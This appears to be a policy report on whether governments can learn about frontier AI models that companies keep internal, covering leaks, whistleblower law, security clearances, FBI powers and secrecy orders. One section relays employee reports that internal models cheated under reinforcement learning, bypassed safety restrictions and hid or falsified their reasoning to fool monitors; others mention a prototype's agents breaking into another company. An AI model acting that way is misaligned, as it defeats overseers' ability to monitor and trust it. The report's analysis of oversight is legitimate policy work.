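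A company could copy both methods. It could credit a model's discoveries to its staff, spread trades over several funds and report software flaws a few at a time. Each precaution would make the system less useful to the company. A trading opportunity may disappear while the company waits for a believable reason to act, and a rival may reach a research result first if the company holds it back.

The company would also be in a weaker position than Britain was. Britain had secrecy laws and wartime censorship, and Germany could not question the codebreakers, whereas the US government can subpoena a company's employees. But officials could still miss the evidence, as the German investigators did. The investigators knew about the losses, but they trusted their cipher machine and accepted other explanations.

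### Research on the next model

A company that uses its secret model only to speed up AI research needs few cover stories. The model writes code, proposes experiments and analyses the results inside the company, so no customer or victim is there to notice. The main outward sign is that the company's later models improve faster, which could also come from better data, more chips, a new method or the AI tools that developers openly use.

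The best public score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a two-month lead, the America First Policy Institute's estimate for early 2026, equals 15 × 2/12 = 2.5 points. One ordinary release adds about that much, so the model's score would not be surprising if the company released it.

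The lead grows if the hidden model speeds up the company's research. Suppose it doubles the company's pace to 30 points a year, while the best public model still gains 15. After t years:

lead = 2.5 + (30 − 15) × t

The lead reaches 10 points after six months, or eight months of public progress. After a year it is 17.5 points, or 14 months of public progress.

Whether outsiders see this depends on what the company releases. If it continues to release its best models two months late, its public scores will begin to climb faster two months after the speed-up starts. If releases normally land within 2.5 points of the trend, observers might wait for a gap of 5 points before taking it seriously. The company's releases would take another four months to reach that gap, so outsiders would recognise the speed-up about six months after it began, and they would still have to work out its cause.

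METR's findings at Anthropic roughly fit this pattern, since counting the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only slightly. But Anthropic was still releasing strong models, which a company trying to hide a speed-up would not do.

### Holding back releases

A company could hide faster progress by releasing weaker models at the pace outsiders expect. In the example, it would release about 15 points of progress a year and keep the rest. Its public scores would stay on trend because outsiders can test only the models they can access.

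The company could hide its best system without losing many customers, because its public model only has to keep up with rival products. For each release, it could use an older internal model or have the hidden one help train a cheaper product. It would give up the extra revenue that a far better product could earn, which shareholders would mind if they knew. If rivals also sped up, it would have to release stronger models to keep pace.

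A company that stopped releasing frontier models would attract more attention, but it could give safety as the reason. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An outside official cannot tell whether a company is holding back a model because it is dangerous, because it is useful for research, or for both reasons.

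Mills writes that some people see a middle course in which companies keep frontier models internal and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and enterprise work. Customers would keep getting new products while the gap between those products and the best internal model widened.

Employees who work with the hidden model would know about the gap, but others at the company might not. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people at frontier labs usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but this result had surprised even many of his colleagues.

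Restricting a model to a small team makes the secret easier to keep, but limits the benefit to that team's work. If models mainly assist human researchers, a company could not double its overall pace unless a large share of its research staff used them. This limit weakens as models take over whole projects, because a few people could then direct thousands of agents.

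## How often have leaks exposed unannounced work at AI companies?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, reporters and commentators revealed unannounced models at OpenAI or Anthropic at least six times. Their information came from employees, an internal document and a badly configured website. An official who only read the news would have known that several of these models existed weeks or months before the companies announced them, but would have had a poor idea of what the models could do.

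| Leak | Route | Time before the announcement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, OpenAI, November 2023 | Two unnamed people | Nearly ten months, until o1-preview | Real project; alarming claims never confirmed |
| Strawberry (Q* renamed), OpenAI, July 2024 | Internal document and unnamed people | Two months, until o1-preview | Right about the aims, little on the method |
| Orion, OpenAI, August and October 2024 | Unnamed people | Six months from the first report, until GPT-4.5 | Real model, wrong release date |
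| Claude Mythos, Anthropic, March 2026 | Draft announcement on a misconfigured website | 12 days | Mostly accurate |
| Stronger Mythos, Anthropic, June 2026 | Two commentators | About eight weeks, if it was "Model 2" | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Unnamed models, OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed people | Unknown, as most of the models had no names | Partly supported by published results |

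### How accurate were the leaks?

The Q* leak was true but misleading. Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) cites two people who said that, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, researchers sent it a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said the model could solve maths problems at grade-school level when given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that a source told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board never received such a letter. It also reports that Altman, after returning to his job, called Q* an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss it.

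Q* was an early stage of the work behind o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it reported that the full model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier GPT-4o model. An official could have wrongly concluded from the letter that a dangerous system was close, or from the maths results that the project hardly mattered.

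The Strawberry leak was more informative because reporters had a document. Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) describes an internal plan for models that could browse the web on their own and carry out "deep research". The plan was accurate, since OpenAI released a web-browsing agent in January 2025 and a product called deep research in February. But the document did not explain how Strawberry worked, and a source said this was a closely kept secret even inside OpenAI. Reuters saw the document in May 2024 but did not publish its story until July.

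In August 2024, The Information revealed the code name of Orion, a new OpenAI flagship model. In October, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December and that researchers had held a party in September to celebrate finishing its training, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model* (2024). Altman called the report "fake news", though Digital Trends (2024) noted that he did not say which facts were wrong. OpenAI then confirmed that a model code-named Orion existed but would not come out that year, as The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) reports. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Verge may have been wrong about the date, or OpenAI may have changed its plans, but in either case an official who believed Altman's denial would have dismissed a report about a real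 model.

The Mythos leak gave the best account of a model's abilities, because it included Anthropic's own draft announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the draft that training was complete. The company claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also said Mythos was far ahead of every other AI model in cyber capabilities.

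Outsiders could check those claims 12 days later, when Anthropic announced the model and published its *System Card* (2026). R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* collects the scores. Mythos scored 77.8 to Opus 4.6's 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 97.6 to 42.3 on problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where Mythos scored 94.5 and Opus 91.3. Mythos also beat Opus by 0.83 to 0.67 on CyberGym, a test of hacking skills. But the table has no CyberGym scores for OpenAI's or Google's models, so it isn't enough to confirm the claim about every other model.

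Even this leak gave the government little extra time. Some customers were already testing Mythos when Fortune published its story, and Anthropic planned to announce the model anyway.

### Why do leaks often come just before a release?

A company preparing a release has to tell more people about the model and write more about it. Anthropic's draft was on its website system because the company meant to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. Anyone with the technical knowledge could request unpublished files without logging in. Two security researchers separately found the material, and one counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on its website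 hours before their launch.

Partners and customers also learn about models early. Microsoft was reportedly preparing to host Orion before its release. Four people who had heard OpenAI's pitches told Reuters that the company was hinting to developers about much better reasoning. In June 2026, a developer found an identifier for Claude Sonnet 5 on a partner's platform, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic完成新版Mythos模型训练，Sonnet 5最快下周上线* (2026).

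A model that a company intends to keep for internal use needs no announcement, sales pitch or hosting partner, so its existence would have to leak through staff, contractors or internal systems. The record of leaks about future products therefore overstates how likely an internal-only model is to leak.

The June 2026 rumour about Mythos is closer to that case. Huxiu reports that Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, said a stronger version had finished training and might stay inside Anthropic to speed up research. A developer known as Chris said a reliable source had confirmed this and that training had ended weeks earlier. Neither offered a document or a test score.

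On 14 August, Anthropic revealed an internal system it called Model 2 in a 186-page risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and that it had not finished the usual pre-release tests. Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the name Chris had thought most likely in June. The rumour could have been about Model 2, Mythos 5.1 or an earlier version of either.

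The America First Policy Institute cited reports that put the end of training for a Mythos successor in late June, while Chris's account, which Huxiu published on 22 June, put it weeks earlier. This difference matters because the whole internal lead may be about two months.

Officials may also know about a model before reporters do. The Information reported that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to US national security officials in the summer of 2024, citing one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. Other agencies and Congress could learn from that story that the technology existed and that some national security officials had seen it.

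### What did employees tell Axios in November 2026?

The broadest leak came on 24 November 2026, when Mills reported on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, although the models did not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

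The main concern was control. The sources said that the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. They gave two reasons:

- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tasks, also teaches it to cheat when cheating raises its score. The model may then bypass safety restrictions.
- Researchers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. The most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a false version to satisfy the people checking it.

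Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another group considered keeping future frontier models inside the companies, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers see risks in internal testing and use too. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

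OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied having stronger internal models.

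With so many sources, one person is unlikely to have invented the story. Public events also support parts of it, including Anthropic's Riemann proof and the role of OpenAI's internal prototype in the Hugging Face attack. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter, so two dozen of them can't show how common their view is. The phrase "far more powerful" is also hard to interpret without test scores. METR, by contrast, could measure a change in Anthropic's pace because it had the company's internal data.

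Some members of Congress responded to the article at once. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. A leak can prompt lawmakers to ask questions even when it reveals little about a particular model. Only an official with access to staff or records could find out which model the sources meant and what it had done.

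### Which projects stayed secret?

To work out how often unannounced projects leak, one would need to count the projects that didn't leak as well as those that did. Outsiders can count the unleaked ones only if the companies later revealed them.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo is a well-documented example of outsiders keeping a company's unannounced work secret. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none in a private match at DeepMind's London office. The referee, an editor from the journal *Nature* and Fan himself all knew the result. The public learned of it on 27 January 2016, more than three months later, when *Nature* published the research. The outsiders had a reason to wait, since everyone involved expected the result to be published soon.

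OpenAI has kept some projects quiet too. The experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 surprised many of the company's staff. The press also seems not to have reported on the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI described it. Only a few employees used that model, and they might have kept it secret for much longer if its agents had not broken into another company.

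Anthropic's August report revealed another internal system, Model 1. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Employees would have more reason to talk about a model much stronger than the ones they already used, so Model 1 is only weak evidence that a company could hide one.

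Safe Superintelligence is harder to interpret because the public knows almost nothing about its models. Either its staff have kept an important secret or they have had little to hide, and outsiders cannot tell which. A model that a company successfully hides and never announces would also be missing from any list of counterexamples.

### What do companies do to limit leaks?

The most common precaution is to tell fewer people. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used a system of "tents" for sensitive projects. Staff working on the Strawberry project had to check that a colleague belonged to it before discussing it in shared areas of the office. OpenAI had also put some of its technology on computers with no network connection, required fingerprint scans for certain rooms and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them. The newspaper linked these measures partly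 to the threat of foreign spying, but they also make leaks to reporters harder.

Strawberry's name and aims leaked anyway, though few details of its method did. People can learn that a project exists from a meeting, a demonstration or a colleague's new job, but they usually need access to code and test results to understand how it works. Tents therefore protect the information that would be most useful to a rival, and much of what an official would need to judge a model's abilities.

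Safe Superintelligence has gone further. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocked radio signals.

Companies have also fired employees over leaks. OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Meta fired about 20 employees in early 2025 for sharing confidential information. Firings may deter some leakers, but they did not stop the leaks at OpenAI, where the Strawberry and Orion stories followed within six months. Reporters can promise to keep a source anonymous but can't protect the source's job. The law offers some protection to people who report to the government instead.

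None of these measures prevents every accident. Five days after the Mythos story, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had exposed the code of Claude Code, one of its most popular products. Accidents may also become easier to find. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can search large collections of public files and recognise patterns in file names that a person might miss.

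### Would automated research leave fewer people to leak?

If AI systems did most of the research on a new model, a company could in principle run the project with a small team. A team member who leaked would be less likely to stay anonymous, because a leaked detail might point to only a few people. Managers could also choose people who agreed with the plan or owned a large stake in the company.

That had not happened at Anthropic by autumn 2026, when models still mainly assisted human researchers. The America First Policy Institute says thousands of employees may know about a new model's abilities before the government does.

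Even a fully automated project would need people outside the research team to approve its share of the company's chips, keep the data centre running and watch for intruders. These people might not know the model's test scores, but they could notice that a secret project was using a large part of the company's computing power. Researchers who lost their work or their access to chips would notice too, and might resent it.

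A company that replaced most of its researchers with agents would have fewer people who could leak, but it would also have more agents whose mistakes could expose the project, even if the remaining staff were loyal. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face had evidence of OpenAI's agents without anyone at OpenAI talking to a reporter.

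## Can whistleblowers, cleared staff and informants tell the state what reports leave out?

A person inside a company can tell officials what chip counts and news stories leave out, such as a model's test scores and the work it does. But American law mainly protects employees who report a broken rule or a grave danger, and keeping a strong model secret often involves neither. Security clearances and FBI investigations are also limited, because the government designed them to deal with spies and crime rather than a company's commercial secrets.

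### Who can report, and to which office?

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Company employees rely on separate laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect them only if they report illegal conduct. New York's labour law also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

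California's SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text of the clause on FindLaw.

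Few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, however. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who uses a new model every day may not count. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this group unclearly defined and notes that outside evaluators have no protection. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected breach to a government agency, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

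Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It does not have to pass the report to the state, so an employee could receive months of updates while no government official learns of the problem. Outsiders don't yet know how many people have used the law, because the Attorney General's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

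The EU protects a wider group, including employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has protected them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act to their company or the authorities. The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. But the report has to concern a breach, or at least conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the Act excludes some purely internal models. The directive also probably wouldn't help someone who works for an American company in San Francisco. British law also covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a rule.

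Securities law offers whistleblowers both protection and money. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed its shares. If someone's information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC can pay that person 10% to 30% of the money collected. An engineer who reported that a listed company had lied to investors about its best model could receive both the protection and an award.

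### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, current and former employees and contractors could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager. They could report three things:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
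- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

The security clause could be especially useful for exposing an undisclosed model. An employee who warned officials that a spy could steal a system more capable than any public one would also reveal that the system existed.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided the case within 180 days, sue in federal court. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay and compensation for other losses. The bill offers no reward for reporting and doesn't mention shares, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay.

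The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

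A rival draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would give whistleblowers less protection. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would cover only people who report a breach of federal law or regulations. No federal law requires a company to disclose its models, so the draft would not protect someone who revealed a model only because officials did not know about it.

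### Is keeping a strong model secret a reportable wrong?

Whistleblower laws usually don't protect an employee who reports only that her company is keeping an AI system secret. If an engineer at a large Californian developer learned that an internal model now did most of the company's research and that no federal official knew, each law would protect her for reporting it only if something besides the secrecy were wrong.

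| Law | When a report about the model would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company misled the state about catastrophic risk or broke the act in another way, or the model poses a catastrophic danger |
| New York labour law | The model poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU whistleblower directive | The company failed to tell the authorities something the AI Act required |
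| Securities law | The company misled investors about its models |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | The company mishandled a serious danger or left the model open to theft |

A model that could hack hospitals or power stations might meet several of these conditions. The engineer would have a weaker case if the model were good only at AI research, because the danger would lie mostly in what the company might build next. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal "substantial and specific" standard suits such uncertain risks better than California's, because courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Even so, she would have to name a particular danger, and saying that the model is much better than anyone thinks would probably not be enough.

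She would also lose a defence against her employer if she didn't suspect a breach of the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she told the NSA about a model just because it was impressive, the company could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. It might hesitate, because a lawsuit would confirm the secret and make the company look as though it wanted to hide the model from the government.

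### What did OpenAI's exit agreements do?

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he risked losing nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from the promise.

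In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's permission before talking to regulators. SEC rules forbid any company, listed or not, from obstructing people who want to report a possible securities violation, but an employee who believed such a clause was valid might still have kept quiet.

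The law has changed somewhat since then. SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and Grassley's bill would prevent companies from using any contract to remove its protections. Neither would abolish ordinary confidentiality agreements. A ban on criticism mainly suppresses opinions, but a confidentiality agreement covers facts an official would need, such as test scores, training methods and the names of unreleased models. An employee can still reveal these safely only in a report that the law protects.

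Protection is also hard to rely on when the company gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected weeks earlier to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Grassley's bill would borrow a rule from aviation law to make such cases easier to prove. An employee would have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

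### What must people with security clearances report?

A security clearance is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. Many employees of AI companies need one to work on military or intelligence contracts, and the company itself needs a facility clearance. Both clearances require their holders to report certain facts to the government.

A cleared person must report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, approaches by foreign intelligence services and most foreign travel. A cleared company must report changes in its ownership, foreign influence over its management, suspicious contacts and any loss of classified information. These duties help officials decide whom to trust with state secrets. They do not cover a commercial model that a company builds with its own money and uses for its own research.

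A cleared engineer might know enough about the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 to recognise that an internal model would exceed it. The clearance would not require the engineer to tell anyone, because companies take part in the order's testing process voluntarily. If the company built the model under a classified contract, the agency paying for it would already know.

### What Jensen Huang did not disclose

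Even the duty to report foreign contacts depends on the cleared person understanding it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of smuggling Nvidia's chips. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report of 29 October 2026 that Lau and colleagues summarise. China denies this. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and does not believe he ever gave her confidential information.

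Huang also held a security clearance. CNN reported that the Department of Energy gave it to him in 2019, in connection with Nvidia's supercomputer work at the Los Alamos laboratory, and that it allowed access to nuclear secrets. Republic World's *Jensen Huang’s ‘US Nuke Secrets’ Access Exposed?* (2026) relays CNN's report that he held a top-level clearance as recently as March 2026, when he joined President Trump's science council, but Engadget's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang reportedly had high-level US security clearance* gives 2025 as the end date. The clearance is no longer active, and one of CNN's sources said the government had recently revoked it.

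On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he understood he "did not have to disclose Alice in the form". According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s security clearance that helped him access US’s nuclear secrets, revoked* (2026), his lawyers had advised him that the forms were correct, but he did not say whether he had told them the relationship was romantic. Engadget notes that applicants must report "close and/or continuing contact" with foreign nationals, but that it is unclear whether the relationship overlapped with the clearance. He may therefore not have broken the rule. But Representative Brian Mast said that in a closed House interview two days before that testimony, Huang had seemed to know essentially nothing about his clearance, including any requirement to report foreign relationships.

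Huang also said he had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026) describes such a briefing as a formal warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone. If his account is right, the government neither received a disclosure from him nor had a chance to hear his response to a warning.

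Lawmakers learned less than they wanted from questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In October he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. But lawmakers said that in an 11-hour House interview he could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought or how much revenue it brought Nvidia (Swanson, 2026, *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony*). An official investigating a secret model could have the same trouble with a chief executive who left the details to others, and would need the company's records and the engineers who ran its tests. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

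Full disclosure of the relationship would have alerted the government to a possible spy, but officials would not have learned from it how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, because a clearance form does not cover an executive's business.

### Can people who have worked on both sides carry information?

Some people know both an AI company and the government well. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the NSA. A former NSA director would quickly see why a powerful hacking model mattered to his old agency, and would know whom to call. But a board member owes the company loyalty and confidentiality, and nothing in his former job requires him to report what he learns on the board. He could argue for telling the government, or he could help the company work out how little it needed to disclose.

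Executives with military commissions also have divided duties. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Their job was to advise the Army on technology, not to inspect their own companies. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an executive who follows it will stay out of official discussions about his company's models, where his knowledge would be most useful.

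Staff also move between companies and testing offices. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Someone like Christiano knows how a laboratory tests its models and what records it keeps, so he can ask better questions than a career official. But his knowledge of particular models goes out of date quickly when the internal lead is a matter of months. Someone who leaves a testing office for a company can tell it what officials look for, which could help the company prepare an honest report or avoid awkward questions.

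Government testers who work on a company's premises have more recent knowledge, and they can report an undeclared model to their superiors without relying on whistleblower law. But they may come to like the people they work with, or hope for a much better paid job at the company. Regulators in other industries have rules to limit both risks. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites the inspectors whom the nuclear regulator stations at power plants with immediate access to monitoring data. The regulator limits how long each inspector can stay at one plant. An AI testing office could adopt both rules.

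### What can the FBI do inside an American company?

The FBI needs a lawful purpose to investigate a company, and having an impressive model is not one. Its main rules are guidelines that the Attorney General issued in 2008. They set three levels:

- For an assessment, agents need an authorised purpose, such as preventing crime or countering foreign spies, but no evidence against anyone. They can interview people and use informants.
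- A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that points to a possible federal crime or threat to national security.
- A full investigation requires specific facts that support the suspicion.

The guidelines define threats to national security mainly as terrorism, foreign espionage and sabotage, and foreign hacking. A company that quietly uses its own model for research fits none of these. But the Attorney General can add other matters to the definition, so the government could widen the FBI's grounds for investigating without a vote by Congress.

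Agents don't need a warrant to use an informant. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect someone who confides in a person who turns out to be working for the government. Wiretaps are much harder to justify. The government must normally convince a court that an American company is probably an agent of a foreign power before it can tap the company's communications for intelligence purposes. Section 702, the best-known surveillance programme, lets agencies target only foreigners abroad. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Lau, Frame and Lennett expected collection to continue under existing approvals until March 2027 (*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Section 702 collection might pick up an AI researcher's messages to a foreign target, but the government cannot lawfully use it to target the researcher.

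In November 1992 Mark Whitacre, a senior executive at the American food-processing company Archer Daniels Midland, told the FBI that the company was fixing prices with its competitors. Price-fixing is a crime, so the FBI could run an operation in which Whitacre secretly recorded meetings for more than two years. In 1996 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $100 million fine. While he was working with the FBI, Whitacre was also stealing millions of dollars from the company without the FBI's knowledge. An informant can supply evidence that no outsider could get, but agents still have to check what he leaves out.

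Most documented cases in AI involve companies as victims. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Google had found signs of the theft and worked with investigators. Agents can learn a great deal about a company's technology from such an inquiry, but the company has considerable influence over what they see and good reason to show them only what concerns the theft.

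Company lawyers may also step in, even when an investigation has clear legal grounds. According to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents examined Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused the Commerce Department of silencing its investigators, but the department says it followed proper procedure.

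There is no publicly confirmed case of the FBI or another agency having informants who report on the models inside AI companies. Agencies keep their sources secret, so this is only weak evidence that no such informants exist. An agency's easiest legal route would be to investigate a suspected spy, a hacking incident or a false statement, and learn about the model in the process. Without grounds for such an investigation, officials depend on an employee deciding to contact them.

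## Can a state declare a private discovery secret, and does that help it find one?

The US government can forbid people from disclosing certain discoveries, even ones they made with their own money. One law gives it this power over inventions in patent applications, and another covers nuclear technology. In the best-known cases, officials used these powers on something the owner had already shown them or was about to publish. The powers help officials keep a discovery secret, but officials usually need another way to find it.

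Ordinary classification, which puts labels such as "secret" on documents, normally doesn't cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own research. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced.

### How does a patent secrecy order work?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 sets out the procedure for patents:

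1. An inventor files an application, and staff at the Patent and Trademark Office check it against a list of sensitive technologies.
2. If publication might harm national security, the office shows the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another agency with a defence role.
3. If that agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office issues a secrecy order. It withholds the patent, and the inventor may not publish or discuss the invention without permission.
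4. The order lasts up to a year. The agency can renew it any number of times, but must decide each time that the national interest still requires it.
5. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The inventor can also claim compensation for the damage the order caused or for the government's use of the invention, and can sue if the agency doesn't offer enough.

An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Compensation is hard to win because the inventor must prove a loss on something nobody was allowed to see or buy.

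The office had 6,057 orders in force at the end of September 2022, up from 5,135 twelve years earlier, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. Many cover inventions the government paid for. Britain has a similar system under its Patents Act of 1977.

Screening patent applications would almost never uncover a secret AI model. A company can use a model without a patent and protects the weights as a trade secret by keeping them on its own servers, which no official screens. A company might patent a training method, but the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months, so a company that wants to hide the method has a good reason not to apply. A purely mathematical result, such as a faster way to factor numbers, can't be patented unless the inventor ties it to a practical use.

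### What does "born secret" mean?

Nuclear technology falls under a broader rule, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it. People call such information "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would hold Restricted Data before any official knew the design existed.

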